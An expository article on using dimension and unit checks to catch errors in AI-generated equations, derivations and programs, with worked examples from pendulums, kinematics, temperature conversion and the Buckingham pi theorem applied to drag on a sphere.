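# Checking dimensions and units to catch errors in AI-generated equations and code

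## Dimensions, units and what a check can establish

Dimensional analysis tracks whether each symbol in a calculation stands for a length, a time, a mass or some combination of these, and rules out calculations that combine them in impossible ways. Students learn it to catch slips in algebra, and engineers use it to plan experiments on scale models. A computer can do it without knowing the right answer, which makes it a candidate for checking the equations, numerical answers and programs that AI models produce. The check takes little effort and rejects any equation that equates different dimensions, such as a length and a time, but an equation that passes may still be wrong in every other respect.

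### Quantities as vectors

A quantity is a measurable property, such as the width of a table or the duration of an eclipse. Its value is a number times a *unit*, which is an agreed amount of that kind of quantity, such as the metre or the foot for length. NIST's *SP 330*, the American text of the international standard, gives the example of a speed that can be written as either 25 m/s or 90 km/h. The *dimension* is the physical nature of the quantity, and it stays the same when the unit changes. The dimension of speed is length divided by time.

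The *SI Brochure* (2019), from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), is the official description of the International System of Units (SI). The SI starts from seven base quantities: time, length, mass, electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity. Apart from plain counts, every other quantity has a dimension that is a product of powers of these seven. The seven exponents form the quantity's *dimension vector*. For speed, the vector has 1 for length, −1 for time and zeros elsewhere.

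The vector form turns physics into very easy arithmetic. Habera and Zilian (2026), in *Automated Dimensional Analysis for PDEs*, add units to software for partial differential equations, and their program stores each dimension as seven rational numbers. When two quantities multiply, their vectors add. When one quantity divides another, the vectors subtract, and a square root halves every exponent (hence rational numbers and not just integers). Mechanics needs only three of the seven components:

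| Quantity | SI unit | Length | Mass | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | m/s | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Acceleration | m/s² | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Force | newton | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Energy | joule | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Pressure | pascal | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Work is force times distance, for example, so adding the vectors for force, (1, 1, −2), and distance, (1, 0, 0), gives the vector for energy, (2, 1, −2). The pi theorem uses the same vectors to determine which combinations of quantities a law can depend on.

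### Why the two sides must match

One can multiply any two quantities, but one can add, compare or equate them only if their dimension vectors are equal. This rule is called *homogeneity*. It comes from Fourier's treatise on heat, *Théorie analytique de la chaleur* (1822). Fourier gave every quantity its own exponent of dimension, partly "to verify the analysis", and treated a mismatch as the sign of an error or of an abridged expression.

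The two sides of an equation must have the same dimensions because the outcome of an experiment, as Thermopedia's *Dimensional Analysis* puts it, cannot depend on the choice of basic units. A stone falls the same way whether its drop is measured in feet or metres, so a law that relates the measurements must stay true when the units change. Suppose an equation has a length on the left and a time on the right. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the left-hand number by 100 and leaves the right-hand number unchanged, so the two sides are no longer equal even if they were before.

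In *Why dimensional analysis works*, Maruoka (2026) explains why human conventions about measuring can constrain anything in the world. A measured value is a number times a unit. Halving the unit doubles the number, and so does doubling the quantity being measured. We can't tell from the number alone which change happened, so a formula that works under changes of unit must behave the same way under at least some changes of physical scale.

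The pendulum is the usual illustration. For small swings a pendulum of length $L$ has the period

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. In the order length, mass, time, $L$ has the vector (1, 0, 0) and $g$ has (1, 0, −2). Their quotient is (0, 0, 2), and the square root of that is (0, 0, 1), a time, as it should be. Suppose that a model writes $\sqrt{g/L}$ instead. The vector is now (0, 0, −1), which belongs to a frequency. The equation sets a time equal to a frequency, and a checker can reject it without having the correct formula at hand.

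The same fault shows up in numbers. For a pendulum one metre long, with $g$ = 9.8 m/s², the correct formula gives 2.0 in seconds and 0.033 in minutes, which are the same period. The inverted formula gives 19.7 in seconds and 1,180 in minutes, which are different periods, since 1,180 minutes is almost twenty hours. Switching from metres to feet would not have exposed the error, because length cancels out of $g/L$. One has to vary every base unit in turn, which is in effect what comparing whole vectors does. The factor 2π is a pure number and does not affect the vector, so the check cannot detect an error in it. Wrong numerical factors are only the best known of several classes of error that the check misses.

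A correct equation can be dimensionally inconsistent if it holds in only one set of units, as Bridgman (1922) pointed out in *Dimensional Analysis*. For example, an engineer can write $T = 2\sqrt{L}$ for the period of a pendulum. This is accurate when $L$ is in metres and $T$ in seconds, because the 2 replaces $2\pi/\sqrt{g}$, which is about 2 in those units. Bridgman's remedy is to restore the hidden constant, which gives what he called a complete equation, one that keeps its form whatever the size of the units. Textbooks tend to leave out this exception. OpenStax's *Dimensional Analysis* says that an inconsistent equation "cannot possibly be a correct statement of physical law", which is slightly too strong.

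He also gave a stranger example. A body falling from rest obeys $v = gt$ and $s = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$. Adding these gives $v + s = gt + \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, which is true in all units even though it adds a speed to a distance. This is possible because a second relation holds between the same quantities. People are unlikely to need that equation, so it matters little if a checker rejects it. The hidden constant is a bigger problem because the checker then rejects a formula that people might reasonably use.

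### Metres and feet

The tests so far are *dimension checks*, which test homogeneity and ignore units. The sum of 3 metres and 10 feet passes a dimension check because both terms are lengths. But a program that stores only the numbers 3 and 10 and adds them gets 13, which is not the correct length in either metres or feet. A foot is 0.3048 metres in NIST's conversion guide, so the correct total is 6.048 metres. A *unit check* rejects the bare addition because it also requires both terms to have the same unit, or an explicit conversion between them. Anything that passes a unit check therefore passes a dimension check, but the reverse is not always true.

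Whether to check dimensions or units depends on what the symbols stand for. In a textbook equation, $L$ is the length itself, in no particular unit, so there are no units to check. Units begin to matter once somebody substitutes numbers. NIST describes a set of units as coherent when equations between the numbers take exactly the same form as equations between the quantities. Metres, kilograms and seconds form a coherent set, but using kilometres with them breaks the coherence because the prefix brings in a factor of 1,000. A program that converts every input to coherent SI units on arrival can then rely on dimension checks alone, provided that the conversions are right.

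### What each kind of output carries

The model output that a checker receives is usually a final answer with its unit, a written derivation or a program. These differ greatly in how much information they contain about units.

A final answer such as "2.0 s" carries one unit and therefore one dimension vector. The checker can only compare that vector with the dimension of the requested quantity. Suppose the model used the pendulum formula with the ratio of length to gravity inverted, got 19.7, and wrote "s" after it because periods come in seconds. The unit would be correct, but the answer would be too large by a factor of nearly ten. A matching unit also doesn't guarantee the right kind of quantity. The official vocabulary of measurement from JCGM, a joint committee of standards bodies, notes that quantities with the same dimension are not necessarily of the same kind. Torque and energy are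 a familiar example.

A written derivation offers far more to test. Dimensions can be checked at every equals sign and plus sign, and the inverted formula fails on the line where it first appears. But derivations usually don't state what each symbol means, so a person or program has to decide that $g$ is an acceleration here and not a mass in grams or a coupling constant. In *AI Buckingham* (2026), a system that looks for scaling laws in data, a language model infers the SI exponents of each quantity and reviews them against retrieved reference records. The system then compares the exponents with those records component by component, and by default it allows up to two revisions. This precaution is sensible because a wrong assignment can make a wrong equation pass. For example, if a model assigns $g$ the dimensions of length times time squared, $\sqrt{g/L}$ has the dimensions of time and passes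 the check.

Some derivations omit units on purpose. Muntz (2026), in *Dimensional Analysis is a Gauge Theory*, describes a widespread convention among theoretical physicists of setting all base units equal to 1 to avoid tracking them. *Physical dimensions/units and universal constants* (2018) classes the resulting equations as numerical-value equations, which hold only in certain units. With the speed of light $c$ set to 1, $E = mc^2$ becomes $E = m$, and a checker that uses SI dimensions will reject it. A checker that is given the convention as an input can still do part of the test. With both $c$ and the reduced Planck constant set to 1, every mechanical quantity becomes a power of energy, so the checker can compare only one exponent instead of three. Setting the gravitational constant to 1 as well makes every mechanical quantity dimensionless, so there are no exponents left to compare.

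Programs, by contrast, state their arithmetic explicitly, so a machine can read it without guessing, but by default they carry no units. A line of code that computes $2\pi\sqrt{g/L}$ returns 19.7 with no unit attached. Habera and Zilian faced the same gap in the Unified Form Language, a notation for differential equations, where no consistency check is possible until a programmer attaches reference quantities to the symbols. Comments or variable names like `height_ft` may hint at the units, but nothing forces the code to agree with them.

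### Verifiers without an answer key

A *verifier* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a model's output. Verifiers for physics benchmarks generally work from an answer key. When the verifier in *StudyBench* (2026) falls back on a language model as judge, the judge receives the reference solution and decides only whether the final answer is equivalent, allowing for unit conversion. It does not grade the derivation. *PhysElite* (2026) asks models to show a full derivation, but its three judges also receive a reference answer and a reference solution, and decide whether the final answer is correct. Answer keys work for olympiad problems, which somebody has already solved, but they don't help a person who has asked a model for a new result.

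Some verifiers try to check a solution's working. *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (2025) describes a "weak verifier" in which a language model splits a solution into steps and writes a short script for each calculation, so that SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, can redo it. This makes the algebra reliable, but a model still chooses what to test. *Physics Supernova* (2025) describes an agent for olympiad physics whose reviewer works only in natural language. The paper notes that derivations from problems stated in words have no reliable automatic check comparable to the one that Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, provides for mathematics.

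Once the dimensions of the symbols are settled, a dimension check takes a few additions of small numbers and no reference answer. Fluent or confident prose does not affect the result. A supervisor who could never have derived the equation can still check it, which matters more as models take on work that their users cannot do themselves. *CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark in condensed matter physics, recommends building dimension and unit checks into how models generate answers, alongside tests of conservation laws and limiting cases.

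How much such a verifier is worth depends on two rates. *Recall* is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. A *false alarm* is a warning about an output that is in fact acceptable, and $T = 2\sqrt{L}$ and $E = m$ would both set one off. Some made-up numbers show how the rates play out. Let a model answer 1,000 problems and get 300 wrong, and let the check have a recall of 20 per cent and no false alarms. It rejects 60 answers, and every one of those rejections is conclusive. The other 940 answers pass, and 240 of them are wrong. The share of correct answers has risen from 70 per cent to about 74.5. In general, if a share $p$ of the outputs is correct and the recall is $r$, the share of correct outputs among those that pass is

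$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-r)}.$$

Getting from 70 to 95 per cent in this way would require a recall of about 88 per cent. If the check wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 700 correct answers, it adds 35 false warnings to the 60 correct ones, so more than a third of all warnings are mistaken.

The check's recall also depends on which mistakes the model makes. If a model learned to keep its units consistent but learned no other physics, it would make fewer of the errors a dimension check can catch and just as many of the others. The check's recall would then fall, and a pass would be weaker evidence that a given answer had no other mistake.

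## Checking an equation term by term

To check a formula's dimensions, a program first parses it into a tree, with symbols and numbers as the leaves and each operation as a node above the things it acts on. It then assigns a dimension vector to each leaf and works upward, calculating each node's vector from the nodes below it. Some operations have conditions, such as addition, which requires both sides to have the same dimensions. The program reports the first node where a condition fails. Habera and Zilian's software goes through differential equations in this order. When it finds a mismatch, it stops and displays a message identifying the sum and the two factors that disagree.

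### A rule for each operation

In the table, dim A is the dimension vector of A, and 0 is the vector of a pure number.

| Operation | Vector of the result | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A + B, A − B, A = B | dim A | dim A = dim B |
| A × B | dim A + dim B | none |
| A / B | dim A − dim B | none |
| A to the power r | r × dim A | r is a known pure number |
| √A | ½ dim A | none |
| dA/dx | dim A − dim x | none |
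| ∫ A dx | dim A + dim x | none |
| exp A, log A, sin A | 0 | dim A = 0 |

The rules for derivatives and integrals follow from the ones above, since a derivative is the limit of a quotient and an integral is the limit of a sum of products. A second derivative subtracts dim x twice. The integral rule is easy to get wrong because dx looks like mere notation. In tests for *AI Buckingham*, two small language models had to give the dimensions of ∫U² dy, where U is a speed and y a distance from a wall. The correct result is length cubed over time squared, but some of their answers left out the length from dy.

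The exponent in eˣ must be dimensionless because eˣ = 1 + x + x²/2 + … If x were a length, the series would add a number, a length and an area. So if t and τ are both times, the decay factor exp(−t/τ) passes the check and exp(−t) fails. The same rule applies to sines, which have a similar series.

Logarithms are more awkward. If p₁ and p₂ are pressures, the expression ln p₂ − ln p₁ breaks the rule twice, because neither pressure is dimensionless, yet it equals ln(p₂/p₁), which is valid. *Many physical laws are ridge functions* (2016) mentions a controversy over whether the logarithm of a physical quantity makes sense. It avoids the question by treating the exponential of a sum of logarithms as a formal way to write a product of powers. A checker can similarly merge logarithms before testing them, so that it doesn't flag correct formulas as errors.

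Some systems use stricter rules. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) allows non-integer powers only of dimensionless quantities. This restriction is harmless because the system first rescales every variable to be dimensionless. In a formula whose variables still have units, the same rule would reject the square root in the correct pendulum law.

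### One equation with four errors

A body that starts at speed v and has constant acceleration a covers the distance

$$s = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

in time t. In the order length, mass, time, v has the vector (1, 0, −1) and t has (0, 0, 1), so vt has (1, 0, 0). The acceleration has (1, 0, −2) and t² has (0, 0, 2), so at² also has (1, 0, 0), and the factor ½ adds only zeros. Both terms are lengths, as is s, and the equation passes.

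The next four examples each add one error to the equation. In all of them, the starting speed is 10 m/s, the acceleration is 2 m/s² and the time is 3 s, so the correct final speed is 16 m/s.

| Right-hand side | Number it gives | Dimension check |
|---|---|---|
| vt + ½at² (correct) | 39 | passes |
| vt + ½at | 33 | fails at the plus sign |
| vt + at² | 48 | passes |
| vt − ½at² | 21 | passes |
| vt + ½at², with the final speed as v | 57 | passes |

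The check catches one of the four errors, the one whose result is closest to the right answer. That result is close only because of the units chosen. With time in minutes, the same wrong formula gives 210, while the results in the other rows don't change.

A failed check shows only that a length is being added to a speed, not which term is wrong. Comparing both terms with s on the left of the equation suggests that the second is wrong. It helps if the program continues after the first mismatch. When aquakin, a package for modelling reactions in wastewater, finds a mismatch, it records a warning, passes the left-hand term's vector upward and checks the rest of the expression.

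The swapped speed is a realistic mistake, and Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026) produce it deliberately in *Neuro-symbolic PRM* to create wrong reasoning steps that still pass an automatic check of arithmetic and units. One of their methods replaces a variable with another that has the same unit, such as the initial velocity with the final one, and recomputes the result so that the arithmetic is still correct. The other substitutes a different valid formula from the same field. They made 140,000 wrong steps in these two ways to train a second model to recognise errors the check misses.

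### What the check misses

All three errors that passed multiply a term by something dimensionless. The missing half is a factor of 2, the flipped sign is a factor of −1, and the wrong speed is a factor of 16/10. A dimensionless factor adds only zeros to the vector, so the check cannot catch any error of this form. Conversely, any wrong term that passes the check has the same vector as the right one, so the ratio of the two is dimensionless. Leaving out a term is also an error of this form, with a factor of zero.

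The factor needn't be constant. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, the Newtonian kinetic energy ½mv² is too small by a factor of 3.2. That factor depends only on the dimensionless ratio v/c, so the Newtonian formula passes a dimensional check at any speed. *CMPhysBench* classifies the use of Newtonian mechanics in relativistic regimes as a conceptual error, separate from dimensional errors.

The next table sorts errors by class but doesn't show how often models make each kind. Measuring that requires data on real model output.

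| Class of error | Correct | Written instead | Dimension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong power | ½at² | ½at | caught |
| Missing factor that has a dimension | ½mv² | ½v² | caught |
| Function of a dimensional quantity | exp(−t/τ) | exp(−t) | caught |
| Numerical factor | q₁q₂/(4πε₀r²) | q₁q₂/(ε₀r²) | missed |
| Sign | F = −kx | F = kx | missed |
| Wrong quantity, same dimension | power = energy/time | power = torque/time | missed |
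| Angle | arc = rθ, θ in radians | arc = rθ, θ in degrees | missed |
| Ratio | efficiency = 1 − T_cold/T_hot | efficiency = 1 − T_hot/T_cold | missed |
| Any power of speed, with c = 1 | ½mv² | ½mv | missed |
| Wrong law that is homogeneous | relativistic kinetic energy | ½mv² near the speed of light | missed |

*Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) also uses the factor 4π in the fourth row as its example of a number that the check misses entirely. *The role of unit systems* (2019) gives two more pairs of different quantities that, like torque and energy, have the same SI dimension: action and angular momentum, and specific heat and entropy.

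A checker that accepts c = 1 avoids the false alarm on E = m but can miss real errors, as the row on natural units describes. Lengths and times then have the same dimension, and every speed is a pure number. This gives ½mv, ½mv² and ½mv³ the dimensions of energy, so the check can't catch a wrong power of v. *Angles in the SI* (2021) warns that anyone who sets a dimensional constant to 1 should not expect dimensional analysis to work.

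### Temperatures with a shifted zero

Celsius and kelvin need separate treatment because their zeros are at different temperatures. Zero length is the same in metres and feet, so converting between them only requires multiplication. Converting 20 °C to kelvin requires adding 273.15, which gives 293.15 K. The argument for homogeneity depends on a change of unit rescaling every number by a factor, which isn't true here.

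In the gas law pV = nRT, entering a temperature of 20 °C as 20 instead of 293.15 makes the calculated pressure too low by a factor of almost fifteen. A dimension check won't catch this error, since both numbers are temperatures. A unit check should, but only if the software stores the offset between Celsius and kelvin. One degree Celsius is the same size as one kelvin, so a program that keeps only a multiplying factor for each unit will store 1 for Celsius and treat 20 °C as 20 K. The unit class that McKeever (2022) sketches, in a paper on physical quantities in programs, has a field for the offset as well as one for the conversion factor.

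The 273.15 offset between Celsius and kelvin applies to temperature readings, but not to temperature differences. If water warms by 5 °C, it warms by 5 K, and a program that converts this to 278.15 K is wrong. A careful checker must therefore treat readings and differences as separate types. Subtracting one reading from another gives a difference, and adding a difference to a reading gives a reading. Adding two Celsius readings gives nothing meaningful by itself, though it can be a valid step in computing an average, such as (20 °C + 30 °C)/2.

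### Extra dimensions and named quantities

Adding base dimensions can catch more errors. In SI terms, grams of nitrogen per cubic metre and grams of oxygen per cubic metre are both mass over volume, so a program can add them without raising an error. The aquakin package makes nitrogen, oxygen and chemical oxygen demand (COD, a measure of organic pollution) separate dimensions, so the addition fails, but somebody has to label every parameter by substance. Some correct coefficients also convert between substances, such as grams of nitrogen per gram of COD. The package leaves the coefficients that balance a reaction out of the unit check and instead checks that they conserve each substance.

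Angle is the most debated candidate for a dimension of its own. The SI defines an angle as arc length divided by radius, so it is a pure number. *Implications of adopting plane angle as a base quantity in the SI* (2016) proposes to give angle its own dimension. Torque would then have the dimension of energy divided by angle, and a checker could tell torque from energy. It could also tell a frequency f from an angular frequency ω = 2πf. *A dual concept of the angle in mathematics and practice* (2024) describes these two frequencies as related but not identical quantities.

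Treating the radian as a base unit would make some correct formulas fail the check. The equation ω = 2πf fails unless the 2π is given units of radians. The approximation behind the pendulum formula, sin θ ≈ θ, also fails because it equates a number with an angle. *Dimensionless Units in the SI* (2014) includes radians in a table of rotational quantities, which gives centrifugal force in newton-radians. A checker that followed the table would flag an equation that balances this force against a weight in newtons. *Comment on Dimensionless Units in the SI* (2015) argues that a base radian would in effect spoil dimensional analysis as a check, and asks whether a diameter would then be a "length-type" or a "radius-type" quantity.

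The dispute is partly about what an angle is. *Comment on 'Angles in the SI'* (2020) argues that a ratio of two lengths has no dimension by definition, so angles don't need one. *On the dual nature of a plane angle* (2026) distinguishes two quantities called "angle", one with a dimension and the other the pure number left after dividing the first by a radian. It says theoretical physics always uses the pure number. A checker could use this distinction, but it would have to insert the missing division by a radian into ordinary formulas. Models mostly write formulas the way textbooks do, so giving angles a dimension would probably cause many false alarms when checking their work.

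The other repair keeps the dimensions unchanged and adds a name for the kind of quantity. In McKeever's scheme, two named quantities can be added only if their names match, so adding torque to work fails. The sum of a named quantity and an unnamed one keeps the name. Otherwise, one could add an unnamed quantity to work, get an unnamed sum, and then add a torque to it.

Multiplication is the weak point, because a product is a new kind of quantity and has no name. Most terms in physics are products. Suppose the two speeds are named "initial speed" and "final speed". Each loses its name when multiplied by t, so the fourth planted error still passes. McKeever's remedy is to put multiplications inside functions that declare what kind of quantity they return. A function that also declared the kinds of its inputs would reject the final speed. But someone has to write the correct formula inside the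 function first, and a person checking a new derivation doesn't have that formula.

### Reading what a model wrote

These checks assume a clean expression tree with a dimension vector at every leaf. Notation is the first obstacle to turning a model's written derivation into such a tree. *Mathematical Language Processing Project* (2014) describes a program that extracts the symbols from formulas and finds their definitions in the surrounding text. The 2 in σ² can be a power or part of the symbol's name, and ab² may contain one symbol or two. Writers also define T and then use T_before and T_after without defining either. The program found 99 per cent of the symbols, but 14 per cent of what it extracted was wrong.

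Models may also write the same term in different ways. The Laplacian of a field u is the sum of its second derivatives in space. *What Should a Large Language Model See?* (2026) notes that a model may write it as a sum of derivatives, as ∇²u or as Δu, so the paper's software converts every equation to one standard form before scoring it. A dimension checker needs the same step, but it is risky because Δu can also mean a change in u, which has different dimensions.

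One letter may also stand for two things. A pendulum derivation can use T for the tension in the string on one line and for the period on another. If the checker assigns T a single dimension vector, it will reject correct lines. In the trials for *AI Buckingham*, GPT-5 mini treated η as magnetic diffusivity when it stood for electrical resistivity. GPT-4o mini gave a temperature difference the dimension of time, perhaps because T is the usual letter for both temperature and time.

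Bare numbers can lead a checker to reject a correct equation or accept a wrong one. A strict checker rejects √(2h/9.8), the time in seconds to fall h metres, because the 9.8 has a dimension that isn't written, as does the 2 in T = 2√L. aquakin is more lenient and lets a bare number in a sum take the dimension of the term next to it, because modellers often add something like 0.000001 to a concentration S to avoid dividing by zero. But this also lets the growth term S/(1 + S) pass, even if the correct term is S/(K + S), where K is a measured constant.

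Software can fill in some of the unit information that writers leave out. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses hand-written rules that convert M to moles per litre and add units that only the context implies. Such rules suit a narrow field better than physics as a whole, where M more often means mass.

Another option is to make the model's output easier to read. *CMPhysBench* instructs models to use only the symbols given in the problem. Zi and colleagues go further and require each step as a structured record that names one of about 120 operations and points to earlier variables, so no letter can change its meaning halfway through. But the format only suits problems that break down into definite calculations, and a separate language model still has to extract the known quantities and their units from the question. That model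 extracted all of them in 95.2 per cent of validation cases, so in about one problem in twenty the record was incomplete or wrong before the reasoning began.

### Filling in missing dimensions

If a derivation contains a constant that nobody declared, the equation itself often determines its dimension. Habera and Zilian give the example of the Helmholtz equation,

$$-\Delta u + \kappa^2 u = f,$$

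where Δu is the Laplacian. The first term has the vector dim u − 2 dim x, where x is a length, and the second has 2 dim κ + dim u. These must be equal, so dim κ = −dim x, and κ is an inverse length.

The same method works for any number of unknowns. Multiplying quantities adds their dimension vectors, and raising a quantity to a known power multiplies its vector by that power, so every plus or equals sign gives a linear equation in the unknown vectors. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) describes software that searches for formulas to fit data and solves all these equations together using exact fractions. This usually takes less than a millisecond for expression trees of up to 50 nodes. For each node, the solution either fixes the dimension, leaves it partly or fully undetermined, or shows that no dimension is consistent.

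Solving the whole system can expose errors that no single rule detects. Suppose the result must be an area and the only inputs with a dimension are two lengths. If the formula uses the lengths only as a ratio, each step is dimensionally valid, but the result is dimensionless and cannot be an area. The software rejects such a formula before spending time fitting it to data.

For differential equations, *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) adds the condition that a shared constant must have the same dimension wherever it appears. In the diffusion equation ∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x², where u is a concentration, D must have dimensions of length squared over time. The equation for the flow of material, j = −D ∂u/∂x, gives D the same dimensions. If a model writes j = −Du instead, D would need the dimensions of speed there, so no choice of dimensions for D satisfies both equations.

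A constant that occurs only once gets no such test. If the dimensions of a are undeclared in the first planted error, s = vt + ½at, the solver finds that the equation balances when a is a speed, and the check misses the only one of the four errors it could have caught. Each undeclared symbol can hide one mismatch in this way. A language model that supplies the dimensions after reading the equation can likewise choose whichever ones make the terms agree.

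*InsightSR* (2026) has a language model infer missing units from the problem description before the search for a formula starts. This prevents the model from choosing units to fit a particular equation. But the inferred units constrain the whole search, so one wrong guess can rule out the correct formula.

The accuracy of such guesses depends heavily on the model. *AI Buckingham* reports 600 trials with three small models. A trial succeeded only if the model identified the right quantities, gave every exponent correctly and passed a review against reference records. GPT-5 mini succeeded at the first attempt in 96.5 per cent of its trials and GPT-4o mini in 36.5 per cent. One round of revision raised these figures to 98.5 and 89 per cent. In six trials, the assignments were right at first but the reviewer's corrections failed the consistency checks.

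It is safer to take the dimensions from the problem statement or a reference table before looking at the equation, and to print any dimensions the solver had to supply. If *a* is printed as length over time but described in the text as an acceleration, a reader can see the mistake at once.

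## What the pi theorem adds to a consistency check

A term-by-term check needs a formula, whereas the pi theorem needs only a list of quantities and their dimension vectors. From these one can derive the form that any homogeneous law relating the quantities must take. The theorem is named after Edgar Buckingham, who published it in 1914 and used the symbol π for its dimensionless products. Hardtke (2019), in *On Buckingham's Π-Theorem*, credits Vaschy with essentially the same result in 1892, and Federman and Riabouchinsky in 1911.

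### The theorem and its proof

The pi theorem applies to n positive quantities whose dimension vectors form the columns of a matrix A, with one row for each base dimension. The rank k of A is the largest number of columns that are independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. A *dimensionless group* is a product of powers of the quantities in which the dimensions cancel. By the theorem, any law that relates the n quantities and holds in all units is equivalent to a law relating n − k dimensionless groups. The rank often equals the number of base dimensions, but it can be smaller. A length and an area have two columns but rank 1, so they form one group, the area divided by the square of the length.

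The first half of the proof counts the groups. If a product raises the quantities to the powers x₁ to xₙ, its dimension vector is x₁ times the first column of A plus x₂ times the second and so on, which is Ax. The product is dimensionless exactly when Ax = 0. The solutions form the null space of A, which has n − k dimensions by a standard result of linear algebra. So there are n − k independent groups, and every other group is a product of their powers.

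The second half shows that a law that holds in all units can depend only on the values of the groups. A change of units multiplies each measured value by some factor, so it adds some amount to the value's logarithm. The lists of amounts it can add are exactly the linear combinations of the rows of A. If two sets of measurements give every group the same value, the difference between their logarithms is perpendicular to the whole null space of A, and only combinations of the rows are perpendicular to it. Some change of units therefore turns the first set into the second, so the law must hold for both sets or for neither.

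Two projects have put parts of the pi theorem into proof assistants, which are programs that check each step of a proof. Botta and Jansson (2026), in *Types, equations, dimensions and the Pi theorem*, state the theorem in the languages Idris and Agda but call it "not implementable" there, because the textbook proof is by contradiction and these languages require a proof to construct the exponents. They do prove, taking ordinary arithmetic as given, that any function built in the theorem's form gives results that don't depend on the units. Bobbin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover*, define the matrix, the number n − k and the null space in Lean. They prove that the Reynolds number is dimensionless, but they don't show a proof that laws must reduce to dimensionless groups. I doubt that these gaps matter much for checking AI output,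 because a wrong matrix is much more likely than a flaw in a short, familiar proof.

### Drag on a sphere

A sphere of diameter d moves at speed v through a fluid of density ρ and viscosity μ, which measures the fluid's resistance to shearing. The drag is a force F. These five quantities give a matrix with three rows and five columns:

| | F | ρ | v | d | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
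| Mass | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Time | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The columns for ρ, v and d are independent, and a matrix with three rows can't have a rank above 3. So the rank is 3, and there are 5 − 3 = 2 groups. To find them, give the five quantities the exponents a, b, c, e and f, and set the total in each row to zero:

$$a - 3b + c + e - f = 0$$
$$a + b + f = 0$$
$$-2a - c - f = 0$$

Three equations in five unknowns leave two free choices. Setting a = 1 and f = 0 gives b = −1, c = −2 and e = −2, which is the group F/(ρv²d²). Setting a = 0 and f = −1 gives b = c = e = 1, which is ρvd/μ, the Reynolds number (Re). The law can relate only these two groups, so

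$$\frac{F}{\rho v^2 d^2} = \varphi\!\left(\frac{\rho v d}{\mu}\right),$$

where φ is a function that dimensions alone cannot determine.

The choice of groups isn't unique. Multiplying the first group by Re² gives Fρ/μ², which works equally well. A checker that compares a model's groups with a reference should therefore test whether both sets span the same null space.

Suppose that a model offers one of three formulas for the drag in slow flow. Dividing each by ρv²d² shows whether it has the required form:

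| Formula | After division | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3πμvd | 3π/Re | accepted, and correct for slow flow |
| 3πμvd² | 3πd/Re | rejected, because a length is left over |
| 6πμvd | 6π/Re | accepted, but twice the correct drag |

The third formula is an easy mistake because textbooks often write the law as 6πμvr, where r is the radius. For a sphere 0.1 mm across that sinks through water at 1 mm/s, the Reynolds number is about 0.1. The correct drag is 0.94 billionths of a newton, but the third formula gives 1.88 billionths.

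A term-by-term check would have given the same three results, since μvd is a force and μvd² is an energy. Any formula in the listed quantities that passes the term-by-term check also satisfies the theorem, because it holds in all units and so reduces to dimensionless groups. The theorem is more useful before there is a formula to check.

### Surplus variables, missing variables and data

If one quantity's column is linearly independent of all the others, that quantity has exponent zero in every group and cannot appear in the law. The standard example is a pendulum's period. Among the period, the length, the acceleration of gravity and the bob's mass, only the bob's mass has mass in its dimensions, so nothing can cancel it. If AI-generated text includes the claim that a heavier bob swings more slowly, a checker with this list of quantities can reject it without an equation.

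Adding a second mass changes the result. Hardtke works through the Atwood machine, in which two masses hang from a string over a pulley and the heavier one falls from height h. The theorem gives its final speed as √(gh) times an unknown function of m₁/m₂. The masses can therefore matter, but only through their ratio. Conservation of energy supplies the function:

$$v = \sqrt{2gh\,\frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{m_1 + m_2}}.$$

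A model that turned the fraction upside down would still satisfy the theorem, even though its answer would be infinite for equal masses, which in reality don't move.

The matrix can also show that a variable is missing, because the column of the result must be a combination of the columns of the inputs. If a model's equation for drag uses only speed and diameter, it lacks at least one variable, because the dimensions of drag include mass and those of speed and diameter don't. The matrix doesn't show which variable is missing, since either density or viscosity would supply the mass dimension.

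Finally, an experimenter can use the theorem to decide what to measure. Testing every combination of ten values each of ρ, v, d and μ would take 10,000 experiments, but testing ten values of the Reynolds number takes ten. In general, according to Botta and Jansson, testing N values per variable takes N^m experiments instead of N^(k + m), where k is the number of inputs with independent dimensions and m is the number of other inputs. The experiments can use whatever fluid and size of sphere are convenient.

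One measurement in slow flow would show which of the two accepted formulas is right, because F/(μvd) is about 9.4 if the coefficient is 3π and 18.8 if it is 6π. A measurement in fast flow would show where both fail. A cricket ball at 20 m/s has a Reynolds number of about 100,000, at which φ for a sphere is roughly 0.2. The slow-flow law gives 0.00009, so it underestimates the drag by a factor of about 2,000, and a dimension check can't detect that error.

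### The list is a physical judgement

All of these results depend on the right list of variables. The MIT course note *The Buckingham Pi Theorem in Dimensional Analysis* starts from variables that are "physically relevant in a given problem". Sonin's MIT text on dimensional analysis (2001) makes choosing the independent variables the first step of the method. Deciding which variables are relevant takes knowledge of the physics, which is what a checker wants to test.

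Drag shows how an incomplete list of quantities can go unnoticed. Without density, the four remaining quantities still have rank 3, so they form one group, F/(μvd), which must be constant. The drag is then a constant times μvd, which is correct for slow flow but badly wrong for a cricket ball. Without viscosity, the drag is a constant times ρv²d², which is roughly right for the ball but wrong for the sinking grain. Both formulas are dimensionally consistent. If a model omitted density, its formula would have the only form the theorem allows for the remaining quantities, and the model might state a wrong answer with more confidence.

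Including an unnecessary variable does less harm than omitting a necessary one. Adding the speed of sound to the list creates a third group, the ratio of v to that speed, and φ becomes a function of two groups. The correct formula still passes, but so do more wrong ones. A checker should therefore include any quantity that might matter, even though this weakens the test.

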